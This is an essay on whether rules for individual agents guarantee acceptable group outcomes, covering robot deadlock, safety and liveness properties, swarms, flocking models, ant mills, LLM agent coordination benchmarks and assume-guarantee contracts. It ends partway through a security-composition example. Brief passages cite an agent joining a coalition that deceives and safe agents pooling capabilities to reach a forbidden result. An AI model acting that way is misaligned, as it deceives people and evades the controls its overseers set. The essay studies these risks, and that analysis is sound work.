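# Whether rules for individual agents can guarantee acceptable group outcomes

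## The question and the terms needed to state it

A multi-agent system is a group of robots or computer programs that share an environment and each choose their own actions. Examples include fleets of delivery robots and teams of AI assistants working on the same codebase. Engineers write the rules one member at a time, because individual members are what they can program, and they often test the system that way too. But the people who rely on the system judge it by what the whole group brings about. Computer scientists, roboticists and philosophers have all asked when rules for individual members guarantee an acceptable result for the group.

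Two robots are in adjoining rooms connected by a single doorway. Each has to reach a spot in the other's room and follows the shortest route. Either robot would get there without trouble if it were alone in the building. But they start at the same distance from the door, so they reach it at the same moment and neither can pass. Neither has a rule about giving way, so they stay there permanently.

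*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) simulates this case on a grid and calls it "two-rooms". Each robot loses one point per step and gains fifty for reaching its target. In one version, each robot planned the shortest route over the full map without accounting for the other robot. In the other, each learned by trial and error, observing only its own position and that of the nearest target. In both versions, the researchers prepared the robots separately and put them together only for the evaluation, much as a factory might combine machines from different vendors. Both times, the robots jammed in the doorway, and neither had reached a target when the simulation ended the run after 30 steps.

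An engineer who examined either robot by itself would find nothing to correct. Explaining what went wrong requires a few terms. An *agent* is a robot or program that senses part of its surroundings and chooses its own actions. A *local rule* is an instruction that uses only what one agent can sense, remember or learn from its neighbours, such as "take the shortest route to your target". An *individual constraint* is a limit on one agent's conduct that an inspector can check by looking at that agent, such as "never step back and never push another robot aside". The *collective outcome* is the course of events that the agents and their environment produce together, here a blocked door. A *specification* states exactly which behaviours are acceptable, for one agent or for the group. A *guarantee* is a proof that the behaviour meets the specification under stated assumptions.

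### From the group's specification to the agent's

Altmann and colleagues give the mismatch a formal statement. Let F be a specification, treated as a test that returns true or false. Let πᵢ be the policy of agent i, meaning the full set of its responses to whatever it might observe, and let π be the joint behaviour of all N agents. A property of the system is emergent when

F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

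where ∧ means "and". The right-hand side is true only if every agent passes the test. In the doorway every agent passes and the pair fails. The inequality also holds in the opposite case, where the group passes although some member fails alone, as when several robots shift a crate too heavy for any of them. Only the doorway kind threatens a guarantee. (Emergence has a longer and more disputed history than this formula suggests, but the formula is enough to state the problem.)

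"Both robots reach their targets" is a test for a pair of robots and has no obvious meaning for one. Altmann and colleagues therefore give each agent its own specification. They write F* for what the designer wants from the whole system and F̂ᵢ for what the designer asks of agent i. The conjunction of all the F̂ᵢ, which they call F̂, is the specification the designer has in effect written down. Nothing ensures that F̂ matches F*, and they trace emergent failures to differences between the two.

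On their account, a designer makes two approximations in going from a goal to a working system. The first splits the global specification into local ones. Designers can simulate the outcome of a set of joint actions, but they usually cannot work backwards from a joint goal to the right action for each agent, and the agents may lack the information to act on such an answer. In the doorway example, F* requires both robots to arrive in as few steps as possible, while each F̂ᵢ penalizes steps, rewards reaching one target, and leaves out the other robot. The second approximation turns a local specification into an actual policy. A programming team or a learning algorithm produces a policy that satisfies F̂ᵢ only "most of the time" or "under certain conditions".

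All software suffers from the second kind of slippage. The first occurs only in systems of several agents, and the doorway is good evidence of it, as the researchers claim, because robots that plan perfectly good routes jam just as robots that learn them do. The researchers' repair also changed the local specification. For the learning robots, they added an extra waypoint whenever the two were equally far from their targets. One robot then made a two-step detour, and both had arrived after 13 steps on average. For the planning robots, they altered the cost of the squares until the two best routes differed in length, and the pair needed 16.8 steps on average. When they designed these repairs, the researchers had already seen the jam and knew where the door was. Altmann and colleagues concede that their worlds are simple and that designers outside them may not know the global specification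 accurately.

A second grid in the same experiments produced a milder fault. Two robots had to gather coins, but in 15 of 20 random layouts one trailed behind the other and always arrived too late to collect any. The robots still collected all the coins, so whether the group "failed" depends on how strictly the designer wrote the test.

### Bad things that never happen and good things that eventually do

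The robots in the doorway never collided, so they would have met a specification that required only that. Computer scientists separate the two kinds of requirement using definitions from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985). The paper treats an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, s₀ s₁ s₂ …. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every execution it can produce belongs to the set.

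A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite opening stretch that cannot be continued into an execution in P. Avoiding collisions is a safety property because nothing that happens later can undo a collision. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into an execution in P.

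"Each robot eventually reaches its target" is a liveness property, and the jam shows why liveness is defined this way. Even after a thousand steps in the doorway, one can describe a continuation in which one robot backs off and lets the other through. The property fails because the robots' rules never produce that continuation, but an observer could never identify the moment when it failed. With a deadline, as in "both arrive within 30 steps", it becomes a safety property, because by step 31 the failure is final. Alpern and Schneider also class freedom from *deadlock* as a safety property. A deadlock is a state in which agents block one another and none can proceed within its rules, and it occurs at an identifiable time. The same jam therefore violates both a safety property (no deadlock) and a liveness property (arrival).

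Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, in their sense of a set of executions, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) explain that the two parts need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. For example, a lone robot's distance to its target drops by one with each step and stops at zero, so the robot arrives. If a second robot blocks the doorway, the distance stops dropping and the proof fails, even though the first robot's program is the same. Freedom from collision is easier to maintain when other robots are present, if only because robots that stand still do not run into each other. For the same reason, robots that never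 move may satisfy a specification that contains only safety properties.

Guarantees also differ in strength. A guarantee is certain if it holds in every execution the system can produce, and probabilistic if it holds with a stated probability. Suppose two jammed robots each toss a fair coin every round to decide whether to hold their place or back off for a while, and one gets through as soon as the coins differ. The chance that the jam outlasts ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that it lasts forever is zero. An endless run of matching coins is still a possible execution, so arrival has probability one but is not certain in the strict sense.

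A conditional guarantee holds only if some assumption about the surroundings is true. Each of the original robots, for example, was certain to arrive if nothing stood in its way. Guarantees about single agents nearly always depend on an assumption like this, often unstated, and adding other agents can easily make it false.

### Robot swarms and teams of language-model agents

A *swarm* is a large group of mostly similar agents coordinated by local rules, without a central controller. In an encyclopedia article, IRIDIA, the artificial-intelligence laboratory of the Université libre de Bruxelles, describes robot swarms as systems whose members sense and communicate only locally and have no access to global information. Such a group is meant to keep working when it loses members, gains members or meets an unfamiliar environment. According to the article, the requirements concern the collective,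 but the designer has to program individuals, and doing this by hand is "more of an art than a science". The article lists the lack of formal ways to verify and guarantee what a swarm will do as an open issue.

A central planner solves the problem in many warehouses, but Zhou and Hunt (2026) explain in *Facultative Swarming* why one is not always available. Central planning becomes computationally intractable for groups as large as the Kilobots, a swarm of about a thousand very simple robots. It also needs reliable communication, which is not available in caves, deep water and disaster sites. They propose machines that follow a planner when conditions allow and local rules otherwise. On their account, a pure swarm still lacks the formal verifiability that industrial certification requires, so the gap that IRIDIA described remains.

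A *language-model agent* is an AI agent whose decisions come from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with access to tools such as a browser or a code editor. Its local rules are partly instructions in ordinary prose and partly tendencies learned in training, so it is harder to verify that even one such agent follows its rules than it is for a robot with a short program. Several agents may divide up a task for one user, or act for different users and meet by chance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers build and test these systems in isolation although they will soon interact. In one of the paper's experiments, two copies of an older model, GPT-3.5, drove cars that had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. The researchers trained one copy to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the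 other to the left, following Indian practice. Either convention works if every driver follows it, but this pair blocked the vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without the special training.

The dining philosophers problem resembles the doorway case and has been tested on language-model agents. Philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all of them pick up the left fork at once, nobody eats. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave the five seats to copies of one model and had them act simultaneously. Deadlock ended from 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 to 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random. Identical agents in identical positions tend to make the same move, which causes the deadlock. With Gemini itself unchanged, allowing three rounds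 of messages before each move reduced deadlocks to 0 in 20 runs. Telling even-numbered seats to reach right first and odd-numbered seats to reach left first worked equally well, but a single round of messages hardly helped. Twenty runs without deadlock do not guarantee that it will never occur, since they are statistically compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%.

A group can also avoid deadlock without anyone eating. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests a later version in which agents act in turn. Five copies of Mistral-Small 24B avoided deadlock in 25 of 30 episodes but did not eat a meal in any of them, so they usually had the safety property but never the liveness property. Their average score was still 0.83, close to the 0.87 of Claude Opus 4.7, whose copies did eat, because the scoring formula rewards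 avoiding deadlock even when no agent eats.

### The argument from individual constraints to an acceptable outcome

Anyone who infers a well-behaved group from well-behaved members relies on something like this:

1. Each agent, examined alone, keeps its individual constraint.
2. Each agent still keeps that constraint among the others.
3. If all the agents keep their constraints, the collective outcome is acceptable.

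If the premises are true, the outcome is acceptable. Each of them can fail separately.

Premise 1 fails when the agent is faulty by itself, meaning that its policy does not meet its local specification. This is fairly common. In the repaired doorway task of Altmann and colleagues, for example, training converged in only six of ten runs.

Premise 2 fails when an agent behaves differently around other agents. Hammond and colleagues give a general reason to expect this: other learning agents create situations that an agent trained in isolation has not encountered. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a manifesto for studying AI safety at the level of interactions, gives the example of an agent that would not deceive on its own but becomes part of a coalition that does.

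Premise 3 fails when everyone complies and the result is still bad, as when the two drivers each followed the convention they had learned. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a different kind of case. If a forbidden result requires two capabilities and two agents have one each, neither agent can reach the result alone, but together they can. Spera admits that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security engineers have known the pattern for decades, but it still refutes any claim that checking the parts is enough in general. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) claims that in networks of language models, too, compliance by each component does not secure control of the network.

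Which premise fails in the doorway case depends on how the constraint is worded. If the constraint is "reach your target", each robot satisfies it alone but violates it when the other is present, so premise 2 is false. If it is "never step back and never push", both robots satisfy it while they stand there, so premise 3 is false. The second wording is better because an inspector can check it by watching a single robot, whereas arrival depends on what the other robots do. The inequality of Altmann and colleagues compares performance alone with performance together, so it detects the failure but doesn't identify which premise is false. A designer needs to know which one it is because the remedies differ. If an agent breaks its constraints only around others, it may help to train or test it around others. If the constraints themselves lead to the jam, stricter obedience won't help, and someone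 has to change the constraints or the protocol around them, as Hasan and BusiReddyGari did with the seating rule.

If a premise is false, the guarantee no longer holds, but the outcome may still be acceptable. If one robot had started somewhat further from the door, both would have arrived under the same rules, and a tester who tried only that layout would have had no reason to suspect the rules.

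## What it means for group behaviour to emerge from individual rules

In the broad sense, a pattern or property is emergent if a group has it but its individual members do not. Examples include a flock of starlings and a jam of robots in a doorway. This definition is too broad, because it also counts the 200-kilogram weight of a hundred two-kilogram robots, which simple addition explains. Philosophers have proposed narrower definitions, and the choice among them matters for guarantees, because under some of them nobody could ever deduce the group's behaviour from its members' rules.

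### Sums, surprises and strong emergence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes the philosopher William Wimsatt's test for whether a property of a whole is just the sum of its parts' contributions. Roughly, a property is *aggregative* if it grows in proportion to the parts and if swapping similar parts, or taking the whole apart and regrouping it, leaves the property unchanged. Total weight passes this test, so an engineer can guarantee a limit on it by inspecting robots one at a time. If each weighs at most two kilograms, a floor rated for 200 kilograms will hold a hundred of them. A jam of robots at a door fails the test because it depends on where the robots stand relative to the door and to each other.

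Surprise is a poor criterion for emergence because it depends on the observer. The total of a long shopping bill can be surprising, though it is only a sum. A programmer who has watched a thousand simulated flocks expects the next one to form, even though it forms in the same way as the first.

*Strong emergence* is a much bolder idea. In the version that the philosopher Timothy O'Connor defended in 1994, an emergent property depends on the properties of the parts but also influences the parts directly, in addition to their effects on one another. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) calls this "uncomfortably like magic" and finds almost no science that uses it. The main candidate is the conscious mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Brian McLaughlin as finding "not a scintilla of evidence" for such powers, though defenders dispute this. If robot swarms had them,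 even complete knowledge of the robots' programs and surroundings might not be enough to determine what the swarm would do. Nothing in swarm robotics suggests that swarms have such powers. Each robot's motors respond to its own program and to physical contact, and the swarm has no other way to move anything.

### Weak emergence

Bedau proposes a weaker notion of emergence for cases like flocks. It applies to systems with a *microdynamic*, a rule that determines how the states of the parts change from one moment to the next. A state of the whole is *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. The external conditions include the starting state, whatever enters from outside and, in a system with randomness, the result of every chance event. Bedau remarks that even a being with unlimited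 calculating power would have to go through the steps, though it would finish sooner. On this definition, the whole has no powers beyond those of its parts.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive one step earlier. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours were alive and otherwise dies. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as a two-by-two block, which never changes because each of its cells has three live neighbours and no dead cell beside it has more than two. The "R pentomino" is far harder to predict, though it has only five live cells. It grows irregularly, scattering debris and small travelling patterns called gliders, and as far as anyone knows the only way to find out whether it grows forever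 is to run it. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

From that point on, the remaining patterns stand still, repeat or glide away, and we can deduce their future from the rule without simulating it, using the same kind of reasoning as for the block. The proof that growth stops therefore combines 1,103 steps of simulation with a short argument about all later steps, which no finite simulation could cover.

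Critics have objected that hardly anyone can prove that no shortcut exists. Bedau admits having no such proof for the R pentomino, but replies that the claim can still have strong empirical support. That is reasonable, though someone may still find a shortcut. The definition is also broad. Even a knife's ability to slice bread may qualify if one starts from its molecules. Bedau accepts this and says that weak emergence is the rule rather than the exception.

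Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that the need for simulation is not enough to make behaviour emergent. The states of the whole must also be algorithmically compressible, meaning that they can be described much more briefly than by listing them in full. A flock qualifies because a single heading summarises the motion of thousands of birds. This requirement brings the definition closer to what people usually mean by emergence, but it matters less for safety, because accidents are harmful whether or not they follow a pattern.

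The R pentomino also shows that a derivation can combine simulation with reasoning. It makes sense to treat weak emergence as a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation a derivation needs. The doorway jam is hardly emergent by that measure, because anyone who knows the map, the starting positions and the robots' rules can deduce it without a simulation. A group failure can thus count as emergent under Altmann and colleagues' formula and still be easy to foresee.

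### Flocks

In 1987 the computer animator Craig Reynolds published *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, which describes simulated birds called boids. Each boid responds only to nearby flockmates, following three steering rules: avoid colliding with them, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them. When the rules conflict, collision avoidance comes first. Reynolds had also tried steering each boid towards the centre of the whole flock, but then widely scattered boids converged on one point at once. When boids responded only to their neighbours, a flock could split around an obstacle and rejoin on the other side, although none of the rules covers splitting or rejoining.

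Reynolds judged the result largely by eye, as an animator can. Physicists wanted a model that they could measure, and *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, 1995) keeps only the alignment rule. N particles move at constant speed v in a square whose opposite edges connect, so that a particle leaving on the right re-enters on the left. At each time step, particle i updates its heading θᵢ and its position xᵢ:

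θᵢ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + vᵢ(t)Δt

Here ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ is the average direction of all particles within distance r, including particle i. The model computes it from the average sine and cosine, so that headings of 1° and 359° average to 0° and not to 180°. The noise Δθ is a random turn, drawn evenly from the interval between −η/2 and η/2, and vᵢ is the velocity. An *order parameter* measures how well the group agrees:

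vₐ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (Nv)

It equals 1 if all the particles move in the same direction and is close to 0 if their directions are random.

Changing only the noise, meaning the size of the particles' random turns, can switch the group from order to disorder. *On the Emergence of Collective Order in Swarming Systems* (Aldana, Larralde and Vázquez, 2009) shows this with 2,000 particles in a square 32 times as wide as the interaction radius. The particles all moved in the same direction when the random turn was at most 18° either way, but their directions were unrelated when it could reach 144°. Density also affects whether the group moves together. Vicsek and colleagues simulated 300 particles with random turns of at most about 3°. In a square five units wide, each particle had roughly 38 others in range, and they all came to move in the same direction. In a square 25 units wide, each had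 about 1.5 others in range on average, and the particles formed separate groups heading different ways.

An inspector could measure a particle's noise by examining that particle, but density is a property of the group. The particles in both squares followed the same rule with the same noise, so any guarantee that such a group will align needs an assumption about how crowded it is.

Even for a rule this simple, physicists took decades to establish what the group does. Vicsek and colleagues concluded that order fades smoothly as noise increases. *Onset of collective and cohesive motion* (Grégoire and Chaté, 2004) found that order disappears abruptly and attributed the smooth curve to the small size of the simulated systems. Aldana and colleagues suggested that the abrupt change might come from the artificial connection between opposite edges of the simulated space. *Coexistence phase of the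 two-dimensional Vicsek model* (Duan, Chaté and colleagues, 2026) reports that order and disorder are separated by a range of settings in which dense bands of aligned particles travel through a sparse, disordered background.

If left undisturbed, these bands can persist for tens or hundreds of millions of time steps, but a tiny disturbance can destroy them. In simulations of about 295 million particles, Duan and colleagues inserted a patch of particles moving against the flow. The patch covered less than one two-millionth of the area but grew into a front that broke up the bands.

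How far this fragility extends depends on the noise. Codina, Mahault and colleagues (2021), in *Small Obstacle in a Large Polar Flock*, had already reported that one small obstacle can destroy the order of a very large flock. *Boundary and bulk perturbations in vectorial active matter* (2026) stresses that this happens only in part of the range of settings, close to the disordered phase. *How Continuous Symmetry Stabilizes the Ordered Phase of Polar Flocks* (2026) finds that at low enough noise, groups moving against the stream cannot grow. These results concern idealised points in groups far larger than any robot swarm, and Duan and colleagues describe the model's direct relevance to real situations as weak. The model is useful to robotics as a warning that small, undisturbed trials can mislead, as they misled experts about a one-line rule.

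### Ant trails and ant mills

Foraging ants influence one another through marks on the ground. Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and colleagues studied this in *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the Argentine ant* (1990), using a bridge with two equally long branches. The ants deposit a scent as they walk and prefer the more strongly scented branch. If A ants have already used one branch and B the other, the chance that the next ant takes the first is approximately

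P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ]

The constant k sets how much traffic it takes before the scent matters, and n sets how sharply the ants respond to a difference. Values of about 20 for k and 2 for n fitted the experiments.

The first ant chooses at random. If ten ants have used one branch and none the other, the next ant has a 69% chance of following them. After a hundred ants, the chance is 97%. A small accidental lead therefore grows until nearly all the traffic uses one branch, and chance determines which. If n were 1, the preference would be too weak for this, and the traffic would usually stay near an even split.

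When the branches differ in length, the same rule tends to select the shorter one. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (1989), Goss, Deneubourg and colleagues made one branch twice as long as the other. Ants that happened to take the short branch finished the trip and came back over it sooner, so its scent built up faster and drew more ants. In most trials the colony settled on the short branch, although no ant had compared the two.

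The outcome changed when only the long branch was open at first and the short one opened after half an hour. By then the long branch had a strong scent, and the colony stayed on it. According to the formula, if 1,000 ants have used the long branch and none the short one, the next ant takes the shortcut with a probability of about 1 in 2,600. The ants did nothing different from the ants that had found the shortcut. Their rule makes a colony agree on a branch, and the agreed branch is the shorter one only if early traffic had a fair chance to sample both. (Language-model agents that see one another's answers may settle on an early mistake in a similar way.)

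Army ants are nearly blind and find their way mainly by following scent and the ants ahead. If a group loses contact with the main column, its trail can close into a loop, known as an *ant mill*. The naturalist William Beebe described one in 1921 that was about 370 metres around and took each ant two and a half hours to complete. The ants circled for two days, and most died. In a 1944 study of another mill, the biologist Theodore Schneirla explained it by the same trail-following that normally holds a column together.

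Every ant in the mill is working properly and would pass a test of the constraint "stay on the trail", both alone and in the column, so premises 1 and 2 of the argument from individual constraints hold. Premise 3 is false, because every ant complies and the group dies. Stricter compliance would make matters worse, since only ants that stray have a chance of escape. The rule is still sensible for an ant that can hardly see, and colonies that follow it thrive in ordinary conditions.

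### The micro-macro problem in swarm robotics

Roboticists call the gap between the robot's rule and the swarm's behaviour the *micro-macro problem*. An engineer may have a rule and want to predict what the group will do, or may want a certain group behaviour and need a rule that produces it. The review *Swarm robotics* makes a similar division, sorting the field's methods into analysis and design. Hamann (2008), in *Space-Time Continuous Models of Swarm Robotic Systems*, calls the search for a rule "global-to-local programming". He observes that swarms often behave in ways their programmers find counterintuitive, because nobody can anticipate the effects of so many encounters between robots.

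Hamann works mainly on prediction and borrows a pair of equations from the physics of particles jostling in a fluid. One, the Langevin equation, describes the path of a single robot as steering plus random motion. The other, the Fokker–Planck equation, describes how the density of robots changes from place to place. In the simplest case they are

dx = a(x) dt + b dW

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(aρ) + (b²/2)∇²ρ

where x is the robot's position, a(x) its steering at that position, b the strength of the random motion, dW a small random step and ρ the density of robots. The equation for the density follows mathematically from the equation for the single robot, so here an engineer can get from the individual rule to the group without simulating each member. The computing cost does not grow with the number of robots.

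The strict derivation covers robots that move independently. To include communication, Hamann extends the model with heuristic arguments, so part of the formal link between the levels is missing where the robots interact most. The model still agreed well with simulations and real robots in tasks such as gathering and foraging, and Hamann judges it accurate enough to help designers. But it predicts a swarm's average behaviour, so it is of little use to a designer who needs to rule out a rare disaster.

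Finding a rule is harder still. With a fast enough model, an engineer can try many candidates and keep the best, but a rule with six adjustable numbers and ten settings for each has a million versions. Intuition doesn't help much in choosing which to try. Few people would guess that raising n from 1 to 2 in the ants' formula changes the result from two evenly used branches to a single trail. There may also be no suitable rule, or several that work equally well in the trials but behave differently in other conditions. For some goals, engineers can avoid the search by deriving the rule mathematically from the result they want.

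### Proof without prediction

Predicting weakly emergent behaviour takes a lot of computation. A simulation covers only one starting state and one sequence of chance events, but a guarantee has to cover every case its assumptions allow. Even twenty identical robots, with no two sharing a square, can be arranged on a grid of 100 squares in about 5 × 10²⁰ ways.

A guarantee doesn't require predicting the details. In the Game of Life, a dead cell with no live neighbours stays dead, so no pattern can spread by more than one cell per step in any direction. The R pentomino starts inside a three-by-three square, so it stays inside a square 2,003 cells wide for its first thousand steps. The same argument works for every starting pattern of that size and doesn't require running any of them.

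*Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules* (Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse, 2003) proves that the headings of a flock's members converge to a common value under a simplified version of the Vicsek rule without noise. The proof assumes that time can be divided into consecutive intervals, none longer than some fixed length, and that the links between neighbours during each interval together connect the entire group. The theorem does not specify the common heading, but for many purposes it is enough to know that the group will reach one.

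The theorem depends on its assumption about links, which excludes cases such as two particles moving in opposite directions along parallel lines, further apart than the interaction radius. These particles never meet and never align. Aldana and colleagues write that the Vicsek model reaches perfect order without noise, which is what one would expect from a typical random start but does not hold for this pair. In practice, someone has to make sure that the group stays connected, because the alignment rule does not do so.

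There is a limit to what can be proved about group behaviour. Conway showed that one can build a general-purpose computer inside the Game of Life. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, so, as Bedau points out, none can decide for every Life pattern whether it will ever settle down. Proofs about a particular pattern or a restricted class of patterns are still possible, and engineers can often choose rules that make a proof easier. If a model has finitely many states, a computer can in principle examine all of them, a technique known as model checking.

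A proof can also show that a rule does not guarantee an outcome. Army ants on a closed loop can follow the trail indefinitely without breaking their rule, so the rule cannot guarantee that they get back to the nest. Showing this requires no simulation, although it would be very hard to predict whether or when a given column will close into such a loop, called a mill.

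## When the properties of the parts carry over to the whole

Premise 3 of the argument from individual constraints is true of some groups for purely logical reasons. Suppose a warehouse floor has marked zones with gaps between them, one zone for each robot, and every robot has the constraint "no part of you leaves your zone". If all the robots comply, no two of them can collide, because robots in separate zones cannot touch. Write φᵢ for the constraint on robot i and Φ for the requirement on the group. Premise 3 holds whenever

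φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φ_N ⇒ Φ

where ⇒ means that every course of events satisfying the left side also satisfies the right. A designer who has proved this once can inspect the robots one at a time, and nobody has to simulate the group. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, explain why "and" is the right way to join the constraints. A history is possible in a world containing two systems only if it fits the descriptions of both, so the description of the combined system is the conjunction of the two.

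In Spera's counterexample, neither agent can reach the forbidden result alone, but the two can reach it together. Spera also shows that safety would carry over to the group if no capability in the system, forbidden or not, depended on a combination of others. Pooling the capabilities of safe agents could then never produce a forbidden one. Otherwise, the designer has to check the whole group's capabilities against a list of the smallest dangerous combinations. Tasks that need combinations of capabilities are common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 multi-tool task records from two public benchmarks.

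### Constraints that leave the group useful

The rule "never move" also guarantees no collisions, so it is easy to find constraints that keep a group safe, but harder to find ones that still let it do its job. Even the zone rule would be useless in a warehouse where robots have to carry goods from one end to the other.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show the problem with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where the only forbidden combination is both choosing 1. Choosing 1 is like a robot driving into a narrow aisle, and choosing 0 is like staying out. If each agent may do only what is safe whatever the other does, neither may choose 1, because the other might choose it too. The pair is safe but the aisle stays empty, even though sending in one robot would have been harmless and might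 have been the goal. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1.

With a shared clock, the two robots could also take turns, one entering the aisle only on even steps and the other only on odd steps. If each visit lasts one step, these constraints guarantee that the robots are never in the aisle together, and each robot can keep its own constraint without trusting the other. Many tasks don't divide this neatly, and in those an agent can do something useful only by relying on what the others will do.

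### Promises that depend on other promises

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a method for proving things about agents that rely on each other. Each agent gets a contract, which consists of an assumption E about its surroundings and a guarantee M that it must meet if E is true. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a language-model agent that handles refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

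To use such contracts, a designer first proves that each agent delivers its guarantee in any surroundings that satisfy its assumption. The designer then proves that the other agents' guarantees, together with known facts about the environment, make that assumption true. Finally, the designer proves that the guarantees entail the requirement on the group. The first proof establishes premise 2 as well as premise 1, because it covers all surroundings that satisfy the assumption, including those that contain other agents.

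Abadi and Lamport illustrate the method with a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. Starting from 12 and 8, the numbers become 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, so the greatest common divisor is 4. In a more realistic version, the first process copies b and subtracts the copy a moment later. If b changed in between, the process would subtract an outdated number, so it is correct only on the assumption that b stays the same while a is larger. This assumption holds because the second process changes b only when b is larger. The second process depends on the first in the same way.

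This looks like arguing in a circle, and Abadi and Lamport use an even smaller example to show when it is legitimate. Two variables, c and d, both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Consider these contracts:

- The first process keeps c at 0, provided that d stays at 0.
- The second process keeps d at 0, provided that c stays at 0.

Both variables therefore stay at 0 forever, for any two processes that satisfy these contracts, whatever their programs. If a variable ever changed, one process would have to be the first to change one, and it would violate its contract while the other was still satisfying its own.

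The argument works only if "provided that" is read precisely. In Abadi and Lamport's version, a contract requires that, for every n, if the assumption holds through time n, the guarantee holds through time n + 1. Both variables are 0 at the start. If both are 0 through time n, each contract forces its own variable to be 0 through time n + 1, so by induction they are 0 at all times. A plain "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" is too weak for this proof. A history in which both variables jump to 5 at the same moment satisfies both plain conditionals, because the "if" part of each is false. A real process could exploit this only by predicting that the other was about to lapse, but the proof still has to rule it out. Abadi and Lamport used the plain form in earlier work, before they found the stronger one.

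Now change the promises and leave the programs as they are:

- The first process will eventually set c to 1, provided that d eventually becomes 1.
- The second process will eventually set d to 1, provided that c eventually becomes 1.

The copying processes also satisfy these contracts, since each would pass on a 1 if it received one. But both variables start at 0, so the processes copy zeros forever and neither variable becomes 1. No process has violated its contract, so there is no first violation to find. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission", which happen at no particular instant.

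The promises to stay at 0 are safety properties, so if they were broken, one agent would have to break its promise first. The promises to reach 1 are liveness properties, which can go unfulfilled without either agent breaking its promise first. Two robots at a doorway would have the same problem if each promised to go through once the other had gone. Both would stay where they were without breaking their promises. One way to remove the circularity is to have one robot go through unconditionally and the other follow. Abadi and Lamport therefore advise writing the assumptions in contracts as safety properties.

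### Relying on teammates in practice

Adalat and colleagues apply circular promises to teams of learning agents and restrict the promises to safety properties. In one of their simulated tasks, two "holders" stand on pressure plates to keep doors open while a "runner" passes through to a goal. The group must keep a way back open for a runner in or beyond a doorway until the runner reaches the goal. Without any assumptions about the holders, a runner could never enter, because a holder might step off its plate. In the contract, each holder therefore promises to stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal.

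The runner's own obligation in this contract is the group's requirement, word for word, so the team meets the requirement if every agent keeps its obligations. The proof must show that the agents can keep them all at once. To check this, a computer starts with every combination of the state of the world and the status of the obligations. It discards a combination if an agent has already broken an obligation there, or if no way of assigning each agent its own permitted actions would guarantee that the next step leads to a remaining combination. It repeats this until it can discard no more. If the combination in which the team starts remains, each agent can choose freely among its own permitted actions, without a central controller, and the team will never violate the requirement.

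In three of the six test environments, including a simulated warehouse, permissions that had to be safe whatever the teammates did could not meet the chosen requirement, so agents had to rely on their teammates. Where these more cautious permissions did work, contracts raised the team's reward, bringing it closer to that of a centrally controlled team.

The proof covers the whole team before the agents start work, and the number of combinations multiplies with every agent. The runner's obligation is also not strictly an individual constraint, because an inspector has to look at the doors to tell whether the runner can get back. The method is valuable because it guarantees an acceptable outcome from decentralized action, but it does this by checking the group in advance rather than each member separately.

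### Secrecy can fail although every part is secure

In computer security, every part of a system can have a property that the whole lacks, even when no contract is at fault. For a program that handles both secret and public messages, one such property is that someone who sees only the public messages can learn nothing about the secret inputs. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (Daryl McCullough, 1988) examines whether such a property survives when systems are joined. A later report, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley, McCullough and colleagues, 1996), has an example small enough to work through by hand.

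System A receives secret messages and can also send any number of them at any time. At some point it publicly announces "stop", then announces whether the total number of secret messages it received and sent before that point was odd or even. An observer learns nothing about the inputs from this, because whatever they were, A may have sent one more message of its own, so both announcements remain possible. System B works in the same way, except that its signal to stop is A's "stop".

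When the two systems are connected so that each receives the secret messages the other sends, both count every message that passes between them. Each also counts any secret messages it receives from outside.

| Messages between A and B | Secret inputs from outside | A announces | B announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | odd | odd |
| 4 | none | even | even |
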